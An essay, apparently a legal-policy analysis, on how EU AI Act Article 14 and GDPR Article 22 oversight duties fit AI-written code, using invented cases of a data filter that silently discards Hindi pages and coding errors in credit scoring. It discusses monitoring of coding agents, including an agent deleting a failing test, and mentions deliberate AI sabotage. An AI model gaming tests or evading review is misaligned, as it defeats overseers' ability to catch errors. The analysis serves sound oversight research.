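# Why human oversight duties written for individual decisions fit AI-generated code and experiments poorly

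## What the oversight laws expect a human reviewer to do

Human oversight duties are legal rules that require that a person can monitor an AI system, check its output and step in when it goes wrong. Two of the best known are in European Union law. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers high-risk AI systems, which are those in the categories subject to the Act's strictest requirements. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older privacy law, restricts decisions about people made by a machine alone. In the United States, a Colorado statute covers "consequential decisions", which are decisions in listed fields, such as employment or lending, that trigger duties towards the person affected.

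Such rules are typically written for AI systems used to make decisions about individuals, such as borrowers or job applicants. AI systems now also write software, run experiments and help train other AI systems, and a mistake in this work can go unnoticed until long after someone has approved it. Two invented examples, a loan refusal and a software change, show how much the reviewer's position differs between these kinds of work.

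### One loan refusal

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a €15,000 loan. The bank's AI system calculates a score from her income, debts and payment history, and the score falls below the bank's cut-off. A credit officer then reviews the file as the overseer, the person assigned to watch an AI system or review its outputs. The officer's screen shows the application, the score, the cut-off and the entries that lowered the score most, including a car loan that the system counted as still open. The applicant's bank statements show that she made the final payment two years ago. The officer therefore overrides the refusal (to override an AI output is to disregard, change or reverse it), and the applicant gets her money a few days late.

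The officer had everything they needed in one file, and the correction reached the only person who stood to lose. A decision-level oversight duty is a legal duty that allows or requires a person to review a particular AI output or decision in this way and change it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human who works as a gate from one who works as a switch. The officer is a gate if no refusal can leave the bank without her signature. She is a switch if the system sends out refusals by itself and she has a day to stop one, because the process runs anyway and she can only divert it. Baum and Laux read the GDPR's wording on decisions "based solely on automated processing" as pointing to a gate. They think the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight points to a switch with a trained person ready to use it, and that this may protect the applicant better.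 An officer who signs two hundred refusals in a morning is still a gate in the causal sense, but she is hardly a safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, makes this kind of routine approval more likely.

It is also not always clear which output the person should review. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The legally relevant decision may therefore come before the bank's officer opens the file.

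The override also leaves the scoring system unchanged. If the system routinely misreads closed car loans, the next applicant with one gets the same refusal, and a busier officer may miss the error. To find that fault, somebody has to run the system over a few thousand old files, or go through a month of overrides and notice how many concern closed loans. A law that requires this work imposes a system-level duty, which governs how a company builds, tests or monitors a whole AI system, regardless of any single output. As Baum and Laux point out, though, a reviewer who reads the logs once a week can only change how the system behaves from then on, and the refusals already sent stand. One law can contain both kinds of duty, and Article 14 covers more than the checking of single outputs.

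### The work inside an AI developer

When companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build a model, they write programs, run tests and make a long series of technical choices, rather than decide whether a particular person gets a loan. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks this work into steps. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them, then turn an idea into an experiment by writing code and collecting or generating data. Next they run the experiment, and if it is a large training run, someone needs to watch for failures and intervene while it is running. The researchers then analyse the results and use them to develop the next round of ideas.

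An experiment might consist of training two small models, one with a new filter on its training text and one without, and comparing their scores. Many such comparisons lead to a model design, which is a choice of how to lay out the network, what text to train it on and which training method to use. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to carry out some or all of this research and engineering. Chan and colleagues describe it as ranging from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do the whole job.

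AI systems have gone furthest with code. Engineers normally change a company's shared code by opening a pull request, a proposed set of changes that is reviewed before it is merged, or accepted into the shared code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May. That figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers had approved it.

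A Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), relays more detail from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AI also writes over 75% of production code there, and a human checks every change before release. Engineers hand over a much smaller share of pull requests entirely to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by itself, though that share rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

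The companies produced all of these counts themselves, and "merged lines", "new code" and "production code" are different quantities. A share of lines also doesn't show how closely anyone read them. The DeepMind numbers are therefore the most useful, because they separate code that an AI typed from changes that an AI made on its own.

AI-generated experiments and designs lag behind AI-written code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates of how often agents complete research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 35% for launching them. In a harder test at the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers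 had published and the models had never seen. The best attempt reached 15% of the human method's gains. This is an early result based on a single technique, but it suggests that a reviewer in 2026 is far more likely to face AI-written code than an AI-invented training technique.

### One change to a data filter

A developer that trains a language model on web pages first filters them with a script, because many pages are menus, price lists or garbage. Suppose one rule keeps a page if most of its words contain a letter. An engineer finds the rule slow and asks a coding agent for a faster one. The agent's version instead keeps a page if at least 70% of its characters, not counting spaces, are letters. Ordinary English prose passes easily and a price list fails, as the engineer wanted.

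The agent opens a pull request of a dozen lines with a few tests, which use English sample pages and pass. A second engineer reads the change, sees that the code matches its description, and approves it, and the change merges that afternoon.

The software doesn't count Hindi vowel signs as letters. Hindi writes most of its vowels as signs attached to consonants, and Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number and a type, classes those signs as marks. Marks make up more than a third of the characters in running Hindi text, so most Hindi pages fall short of 70% letters and the software discards them.

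Nobody notices the error at first, because Hindi is a small part of the collection and the overall share of discarded pages barely changes. During the two-month training run, the usual measure of progress, how well the model predicts its training text, looks normal because that text now contains hardly any Hindi. If the developer's pre-release tests include Hindi, the first sign of the error is a poor Hindi score about ten weeks after the merge. If the tests are mostly in English, the first sign is a complaint from a user in Lucknow. The complaint shows only that the model is bad at Hindi, which could have several causes, so somebody has to trace the problem to a dozen lines of code that a colleague approved months earlier.

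The change contained a latent flaw, which is an error that is present when work is approved but shows only later, in use, in combination with other parts or across many cases. Engineers call such a flaw an escaped defect when it is found only after the review that was meant to catch it. They can restore the script in minutes by reversing the change, but the model has already trained without those pages. The developer must either train it further on the missing text or leave the repair to the next model.

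This story is limited evidence. A reviewer who knew how Unicode treats Hindi would have stopped the change on the first day, as would a single Hindi page among the tests or a count of discarded pages by language. A human engineer could also have written the same rule. Nobody in the story, including the agent, meant any harm. Deliberate sabotage by an AI system is a separate problem that needs other defences.

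Also, the three laws probably don't cover such a change, since a coding agent that edits a filter decides nothing about anybody's loan or job. But the developers have voluntarily adopted much the same safeguard. The engineer's approval that Pichai mentions is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense if code cannot be added without it, and a legislature that wanted to regulate AI-run research would find review and override the most readily available tool. That tool may work well enough, so the claim that it fits this work poorly needs evidence in each case.

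### Five assumptions behind review and override

Review and override saved the loan applicant because five things were true of her case. A duty that relies on the same method assumes them:

1. There is a discrete output that somebody can pick up and examine.
2. The output affects an identifiable person.
3. A competent reader can see the flaw at the time of review.
4. An override prevents the harm.
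5. The volume of work leaves the reviewer time to look.

A pull request is a clearly discrete output, so the filter change seems to meet that requirement. But the damage to the model came from applying the new rule to a particular collection of pages and then training on the result, and the reviewer never saw that combination. The change also didn't single out any identifiable person. Many Hindi speakers got a somewhat worse product, but none of them received a letter, and there was no decision that any one of them could contest.

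Whether a competent reader can see a flaw depends partly on the reader. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that people may find AI-introduced errors harder to notice, but good engineers missed errors before AI wrote code. Anthropic now has a Claude model review every proposed change before it can merge. When the company ran that reviewer on its past code, written by engineers it ranks among the best in the world at this work, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is Anthropic's own finding about its own product. If it is accurate, the automated reviewer would have stopped many bugs that people let through, but about two thirds would still have got past it.

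In software, the closest equivalent to an override is the rollback, which reverses a change that has already gone in. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* quotes Pichai's figures for the first four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest model: engineers submitted 30% more changes and rolled back a third fewer. These figures are encouraging, since one would expect rollbacks to rise if AI-written code were simply worse. Mint adds that they do not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI or whether it will last. Because they cover only four weeks, they also exclude flaws discovered later, such as the filter error.

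Time to look is the scarcest of the five at a developer whose engineers each direct many agents. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read them all, and Anthropic names human code review as a new bottleneck. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August about 30,000 agents were working at a time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human being. That ratio of one in 2,000 gives an idea of how selective a company becomes with human attention when machines produce most of the material, although it does not measure how much code goes unread, because transcripts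 are not pull requests.

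## The EU AI Act's human oversight article

Article 14 of the AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the provider might be a software firm and the deployer the bank. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both.

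### What the article requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The paragraph covers risks that may arise from intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, in particular any that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

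Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider of credit-scoring software might build a screen that shows which entries lowered a score, and instruct the bank to have an officer review every refusal close to the cut-off.

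Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the system's output correctly;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
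- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

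Article 14 mostly covers what the provider must make possible. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that gave the job to a trainee with no power to change a refusal would breach that rule, however good the software's review screen was. Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

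The Act's high-risk rules, including the human oversight article, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. The guidelines are non-binding and deal only with classification. The Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements, so for now readers have to rely mainly on the Act's text to work out what "effective" oversight means.

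### Which systems the article covers

An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a lift or medical device that needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission treats this list as exhaustive unless the Commission formally amends it.

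Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence "the outcome of decision making", so even the exemption is worded as if the typical danger were a bad decision about somebody.

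Software development is not one of the eight areas, so a coding assistant sold for writing and editing code is not high-risk on its face. A tool that scored engineers' performance from their pull requests would be, because evaluating workers is a listed use. A coding agent can write software for a water company without becoming a safety component of the water supply, although the program it writes might be one. The Act also has two research exclusions, shown in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first covers AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development work on AI before release, except testing in real-world conditions.

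If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. An agent sold for coding, recruitment and everything else could therefore be high-risk. But the reason would be the recruitment, and the aim of oversight would still be to protect job applicants.

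### Testing the five abilities on a latent flaw

Suppose Article 14 did apply to the coding agent that rewrote the data filter, and the engineer who approved the change was the overseer. The engineer is competent, has the authority to refuse any change and has read the provider's instructions. Monitoring the agent and stopping it (points (a) and (e)) are still useful for this kind of work. Interpreting and reversing its output (points (c) and (d)) are much less useful, because the engineer has no reason to distrust this output.

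Monitoring would catch many problems. An engineer following the agent's work could see it delete a failing test or edit unrelated files, and step in. But the filter flaw hardly showed in the total number of discarded pages, which is the natural figure to watch. An overseer can detect an anomaly only if someone has chosen a measure in which it appears, such as a count of discarded pages by language.

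The other half of point (a), understanding the system's limitations, might have prompted that choice. If the provider had warned that the agent tends to test text-processing code on English samples, the engineer could have added a Hindi page in a minute. But the provider would have had to know about the weakness, which may become clear only after many flawed changes. A team that traces its escaped defects back to the changes that caused them could discover such a pattern and tighten its checks. This is probably the best use of point (a) for code, although it helps only with later changes.

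Awareness of automation bias, under point (b), helps an overseer who would otherwise approve without looking. Experiments are needed to show whether a warning changes what people do, but even a fully alert engineer could have approved the filter, because the code matched its description. A second, more suspicious reading would have led to the same conclusion unless it prompted the engineer to run a different test.

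Point (c) fits code less well. A credit officer may need help to interpret a score of 540, because the number doesn't show which entries produced it. The engineer, by contrast, could see exactly what the new rule did and interpreted it correctly, but didn't know the fact about Unicode or that the page collection included Hindi. A tool that explained why the agent had chosen the rule would probably have reported that it was faster, which was true.

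The engineer also has every power in point (d). They can reject the change before it merges or reverse it afterwards, but at review it looks like a sensible improvement, so they see no reason to do either. By the time they have a reason to reverse it, reversing it no longer repairs the model. The first part of point (d), the power not to use the system at all, is more promising. A team could decide in advance not to use the agent on data filters, because errors there stay hidden for so long. The team would need to judge only the type of work and would not have to find a fault in any particular change.

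A stop button works well against an agent that is doing damage as it runs, for example by deleting files. The halt has to leave the system in a safe state, so a half-finished change should not remain in the shared code. But the agent that wrote the filter finished its job in an afternoon, so by the time the model is training, there is no running agent to stop. Someone could still interrupt the training run, which is a separate process, and save several weeks of computing, but they would first have to know about the Hindi pages.

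### Whether Article 14 is a duty to check outputs

A defender of Article 14 would say that this test is unfair because it considers only one engineer reviewing one pull request. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they inspect every output, and paragraph 4 says what overseers must be able to do "as appropriate". Paragraph 5 supports this reading, because there the legislators expressly required people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it, and they did so for only one kind of system.

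Baum and Laux similarly treat the Act's overseer as a switch, a person who can intervene without taking part in every decision. An engineer who must approve each change may also be the overseer, but Baum and Laux warn that combining the roles can reduce the critical distance that oversight needs. They suggest adding other people at a higher level to review patterns across many outputs.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, also reads the article broadly. Its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of oversight: intervening in every decision cycle, intervening during the system's life cycle and while monitoring its operation, and deciding how and when to use the system at all. The agency considers intervening in every decision cycle impossible or undesirable in many cases. It adds that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the verification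 and governance must be.

On this broader reading, the provider in the filter case could design the coding agent to run any changed filter on sample pages in twenty languages and show the engineer how many pages each version kept. The engineer would then see the sharp drop in Hindi pages. The deployer could bar the agent from merging changes to training data until someone had looked at those figures. Baum and Laux call this kind of control anticipatory, because a person sets the limits before the system acts. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to intervene, although someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They think such control may remain workable for AI agents even where the speed, opacity and scale of the agents' actions make human monitoring ineffective.

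In Article 14, paragraph 5 and points (c) and (d) of paragraph 4 concern particular outputs, but point (a) of paragraph 4 and the stop button concern the system's operation, and paragraph 3 allows many kinds of measures. The article therefore includes a duty to oversee individual decisions, but it does not simply require a person to check each AI output.

The broader reading still leaves a gap because paragraph 1 covers the period when a system is "in use". The coding agent is in use when it edits the filter, but the harm appears later, in a language model that is a separate system with its own users. A complaint from Lucknow about bad Hindi goes to the people responsible for that model. If the developer uses the agent every day for years, the period of use can fairly be read to include the day of the complaint, which would let the overseer adjust the agent once the flaw came to light. But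 that reading does not oblige anyone to tell the overseer that the bad Hindi came from the agent's change.

Paragraph 2 narrows the article further by limiting its aim to reducing risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may emerge when someone uses the system for its intended purpose or misuses it foreseeably. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so the article covers some downstream effects. But a coding agent that edits a filter is doing what its provider intends. A model that is worse at Hindi serves Hindi speakers poorly, but any damage to people's rights would usually depend on how another organisation later used the model. The agent's provider could hardly list all of those uses.

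In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) takes the same words, "in use", as a reason for closer checking. If an agent can read, export and delete data, each step might be harmless on its own while the sequence amounts to stealing the data. He therefore thinks a deployer needs a recorded decision to allow each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person. He promotes an open-source tool that produces such records, so he has an interest in this interpretation. Another contributor, Wehrung, replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions.

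Both have a point about stolen data, but neither approach would help much with the filter. The agent read a file, edited it, ran some tests and opened a pull request, which is what a coding agent is supposed to do, and it needed the permissions it used. A perfect record of those actions would help an investigator afterwards, but it would contain nothing unusual enough to send the change to a person, and a person reviewed the change anyway.

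Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, analyses Article 14 in a chapter of a 2026 commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she groups the requirements of effective oversight around the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and the environment in which they work. The engineer who approved the filter had all the authority they needed and understood the code, but did not understand what it would do to the page collection. They would have learned this if their work environment had required page counts by language, but probably not by spending another hour on the same dozen lines.

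Fink has also argued, in a podcast interview about her research, that people are not good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but do better at giving an affected person a hearing. This is a strength of human oversight in the loan case, where the applicant can explain that she has paid off her car. Nobody can give a language model's future users a hearing about a change to a filter. Fink also warns organisations not to relax their other safeguards because a human is involved, and the AI Act includes several such safeguards for high-risk systems.

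### When AI writes the code of a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for it whether an engineer or a coding agent wrote the code. Suppose the firm behind the bank's credit-scoring system asks an agent to rewrite the part that reads loan records. The new version treats a loan as closed only if the record contains a closing date. One lender leaves that field blank and marks closed loans with a code instead, so the system now counts that lender's closed loans as open. An engineer approves the change. If one applicant in 200 has such a loan, the flaw is easy to miss in testing, but it will affect a thousand people once the system has scored 200,000 applications.

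Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, take measures against them and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A provider that has listed misread credit records as a risk should have test files for them, and these may include the lender with the blank field. If nobody has thought of that lender, the tests will pass. The process therefore depends on someone foreseeing the problem, just as monitoring depended on someone choosing to count pages by language.

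The accuracy requirement in Article 15 can miss this kind of problem. Suppose the firm tests the system on 10,000 old files, 50 of which contain the problem, and the old version got 92% of all the files right. If the new version gets all 50 wrong where the old one got them right, accuracy falls only to 91.5%. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not set a number, so the new version would pass if the firm had set its own threshold at 90%. The firm would easily see the 50 errors if it broke the results down by lender.

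Article 17 probably gives the provider its best chance of catching the flaw before release. It requires a quality management system with written procedures for checking designs, for testing before, during and after development, and for managing modifications. Such a procedure could require the firm to run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 files whenever someone changes the code that reads records. The agent's task was to rewrite that code without changing the results, so fifty files with different scores would reveal a problem, even to an engineer who had never heard of the lender. But Article 17 does not prescribe this comparison. A firm's procedure could require only an engineer's approval and a set of passing tests, and the flaw would get through both.

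Under the Act, a change to a system already on the market can require a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification". This includes a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. Here the firm believes it has only tidied up some code, and it would have no reason to think the change was substantial until it found the flaw.

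Post-market monitoring applies once the system is in use. The text from Osborne Clarke defines it as the provider's work to collect and review experience from use, to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 26(5) requires deployers to pass relevant information back to the provider, although a bank can meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. If credit officers at several banks override refusals that were based on loans already closed, the provider can see that the cases involve the same lender and fix the code for everyone.

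By the time the system is repaired, some people have been refused, and the provider and the banks then have to find them. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, and banks keep theirs under financial record-keeping rules. If a deployer deletes logs after six months and a flaw goes unnoticed for eight, the first two months of affected decisions may be hard to trace.

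These duties cover the agent's mistake because the mistake ended up in a system that decides who gets credit. The data filter ended up in a general-purpose language model, which the Act regulates under a separate chapter. The high-risk rules would apply to the filter's flaw only later, for example if another company used the model to grade Hindi essays in schools, since evaluating learning outcomes is a listed use. That company would have to test its product's accuracy and might well notice that the grading was poor. It could then choose another model, but it couldn't repair the filter and probably couldn't learn that the filter was the cause.

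## GDPR Article 22 and the right to human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act places duties on the companies that build and use an AI system. Article 22 has applied since May 2018. It covers every sector, so a borrower who is refused a loan doesn't have to show that the bank's software falls into a high-risk category.

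### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, breaks this into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, automated processing alone must produce it, and its effect must be legal or comparably serious. Cancelling somebody's housing benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a covered decision. A film recommendation would normally fall outside the article.

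The EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. It therefore applies whether or not anybody invokes it, even though the phrase "right not to be subject" sounds as if the person has to object first.

TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions to the prohibition. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards.

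The right to human intervention is close to a pure decision-level oversight duty, because it concerns one decision about one person and applies only when that person asks. Oddly, if a credit officer takes a real part in every refusal, the refusals are no longer "solely" automated, so Article 22 does not apply and the applicant has no right under paragraph 3 to a second look.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

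A company might try to escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the machine decides. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" has long worried lawyers for this kind of reason. In their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, finalised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the authorities still treat the decision as solely automated. When an applicant asks for human intervention, the authorities expect a thorough assessment that includes anything the applicant has added.

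In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled similarly on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had made the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

Workload therefore matters as well as formal authority. A credit officer who handles 200 refusals in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each. If she goes a year without changing one, the bank will struggle to show that she influences the results, although few changes could also mean that the system is good.

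The engineer who approved the data filter would do well on most of this test, but "all the relevant data" is hard to define for a code review. For a change to a credit-scoring program, the relevant data include the records of people who have not yet applied.

### How far back the SCHUFA ruling reaches

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind her score and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. According to TLT, SCHUFA also argued that it had made no automated decision, because the lender was responsible for accepting or refusing her application.

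The Court disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which a poor score almost always led to refusal. Whether the ruling applies therefore depends on how lenders use the score. If a bank treated it as one of ten considerations and often lent to people with poor scores, the relevant decision would probably be the bank's.

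The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. A credit agency knows how it computes a score but could claim that it makes no decision, and the bank that does decide usually cannot explain the score. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, after the ruling, the agency must comply with Article 22 and not just the lender.

One can reasonably argue for going one step further back, to the code that computes the score. The code determines the score more strictly than the score determines the bank's decision, because the bank can ignore the score. If a coding agent introduces an error into the calculation, merging that change may already determine the outcome for some future applicants.

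The Court's reasoning, however, probably covers only the score and not the code that calculates it. The ruling concerns a value that an agency calculates from a particular person's data to predict whether that person will pay. A code change applies to everybody, and until the program runs on someone's file, no affected person can express a view or contest anything. The gap that worried the Court is also smaller here, because an agency that runs its own code is already responsible for the resulting scores and can repair the program.

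This last point is weaker if the bank buys scoring software and runs it itself. The bank is the "controller", the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. If the software firm never handles the applicants' data, it is usually not a controller, and Article 22 then gives a refused applicant no claim against it, even if only its engineers can correct the error. The AI Act would fill much of this gap by making the firm responsible as the provider of a high-risk system.

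The data filter is even further from Article 22. The article would cover the filter only if a court treated a model's poor Hindi as a decision about each Hindi speaker, which would go well beyond the SCHUFA ruling.

### What an explanation can uncover

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a related right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.

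Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that the agency could instead tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

Such an explanation could uncover some coding errors. Suppose the bank tells the applicant with the paid-off car loan that she would have been approved without that debt. She can spot the error faster than anyone at the bank. Because the explanation must describe what was "actually applied", the bank also has to find out what its program did. If the bank's manual says closed loans are irrelevant but the program counts them, an explanation copied from the manual would be false.

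Other errors produce believable explanations. Suppose the designers wanted the program to deduct 3 points for a recent house move, but it deducts 9. The bank truthfully tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had not moved in March. She did move in March, and she does not know how much a move should count, so she has no reason to suspect an error. Somebody would have to compare the program with its design to find the mistake.

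### One coding error among 100,000 applicants

Individual reviews can reveal only a small part of an error. Suppose a bank decides on loans automatically under the contract exception and offers a human review to anyone it refuses. A coding agent then simplifies the calculation of annual income so that it always multiplies an applicant's monthly pay by 12, instead of by the number of salary payments a year.

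In Spain and Austria, many employees receive their annual salary in 14 payments. Someone who gets €2,000 fourteen times a year earns €28,000, but the new program records €24,000. At this bank, 2,000 of 100,000 applicants are paid this way. The program would refuse 400 of them if it had their correct income, but because of the error it refuses 700. It still refuses 20% of the other 98,000 applicants, as before. Of all refused applicants, 5% ask for a review.

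| | Applicants | Refusals without the error | Refusals with the error | Reviews | Reviews of refusals due to the error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 salary payments | 2,000 | 400 | 700 | 35 | 15 |
| Other applicants | 98,000 | 19,600 | 19,600 | 980 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,300 | 1,015 | 15 |

The reviewers therefore see 1,015 refusals, and the error caused about 15 of them, or one in 68. If 20 reviewers share the work equally, each sees fewer than one of those 15 on average. The bank's refusal rate rises from 20% to 20.3%, which is unlikely to alarm anyone.

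Even if the reviewers reverse all 15 refusals, about 285 people still have no loan because of a mistake they never learned about. The program also still contains the error, so the next 100,000 applicants will include another 300 wrong refusals.

The 5% figure is invented, and people may be more likely to ask for a review when a refusal is wrong. A good explanation would encourage them to ask, since an applicant who sees her income listed at €4,000 below the real figure has a reason to complain. If 30% of the wrongly refused applicants asked, the reviewers could help 90 of them and would miss 210. Even if all 300 asked and got their loans, the reversals alone would not correct the calculation for the next applicant.

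An error in the other direction would be even harder to find this way. If the program overstated people's incomes, the bank would lend to some who could not afford the repayments. These borrowers might suffer more than the people the bank refused, but hardly anybody asks a bank to reconsider an approval.

### What logged reversals can reveal

Fifteen reversals may still be enough to find the error if the bank keeps the right records. Suppose the reviewers also reverse 30 refusals for unrelated reasons, and none of those applicants had 14 salary payments. If the log records only whether each refusal was upheld or reversed, the bank sees 45 reversals in 1,015 reviews, or 4.4%, compared with 3% before the change. A manager might attribute the difference to chance or a generous reviewer.

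If the bank sorts the same reviews by the number of salary payments, the picture is much clearer. Reviewers reversed 15 of 35 refusals for people with 14 payments, or 43%, but only 30 of 980 for everyone else, or 3%. To make that comparison, the log needs to contain:

- the values the program used and the values the reviewer found to be correct, such as €24,000 and €28,000;
- a reason specific enough to separate "income miscalculated" from "applicant sent a new payslip";
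- the date and the version of the software that made the decision;
- facts that might link the cases, such as the number of salary payments;
- the reviews that changed nothing, because the bank needs them to calculate the share of reversals.

The software version is especially useful for finding coding errors, because nobody has to guess in advance which applicants a change will affect. If the reason "income miscalculated" first appears just after a new release and keeps recurring, the engineers know which changes to examine. They can then run the old and new versions on all 100,000 files and list the 300 people whose results differ. Reviews requested by 15 of those people could therefore help the bank find the other 285.

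If the bank receives 100,000 applications a year, one of the 15 cases reaches a reviewer about every three and a half weeks. Three similar reversals might make an attentive manager suspicious, but by then the error would have affected decisions for more than two months.

Article 22 does not require the bank to keep such a log or look for other people with the same problem. Article 5 comes closer, because it requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data without delay. An income of €24,000 recorded for someone who earns €28,000 is arguably inaccurate data, so once the bank knew the cause, it would have to correct all 2,000 records and not just the 15 it had reviewed. The GDPR's preamble also calls for measures to correct the causes of inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors, and the authorities' guidelines recommend regular quality checks and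 audits of algorithms.

The GDPR therefore covers more than the right to human intervention. But it also limits how long a bank may keep personal data, and a bank that has deleted the refused applications cannot rerun them.

Logging works in this example because each reversal comes with a file and a correct figure for comparison. The data filter produces no refusals, so there are no reversals to log.

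### Where the proposed change to Article 22 stands

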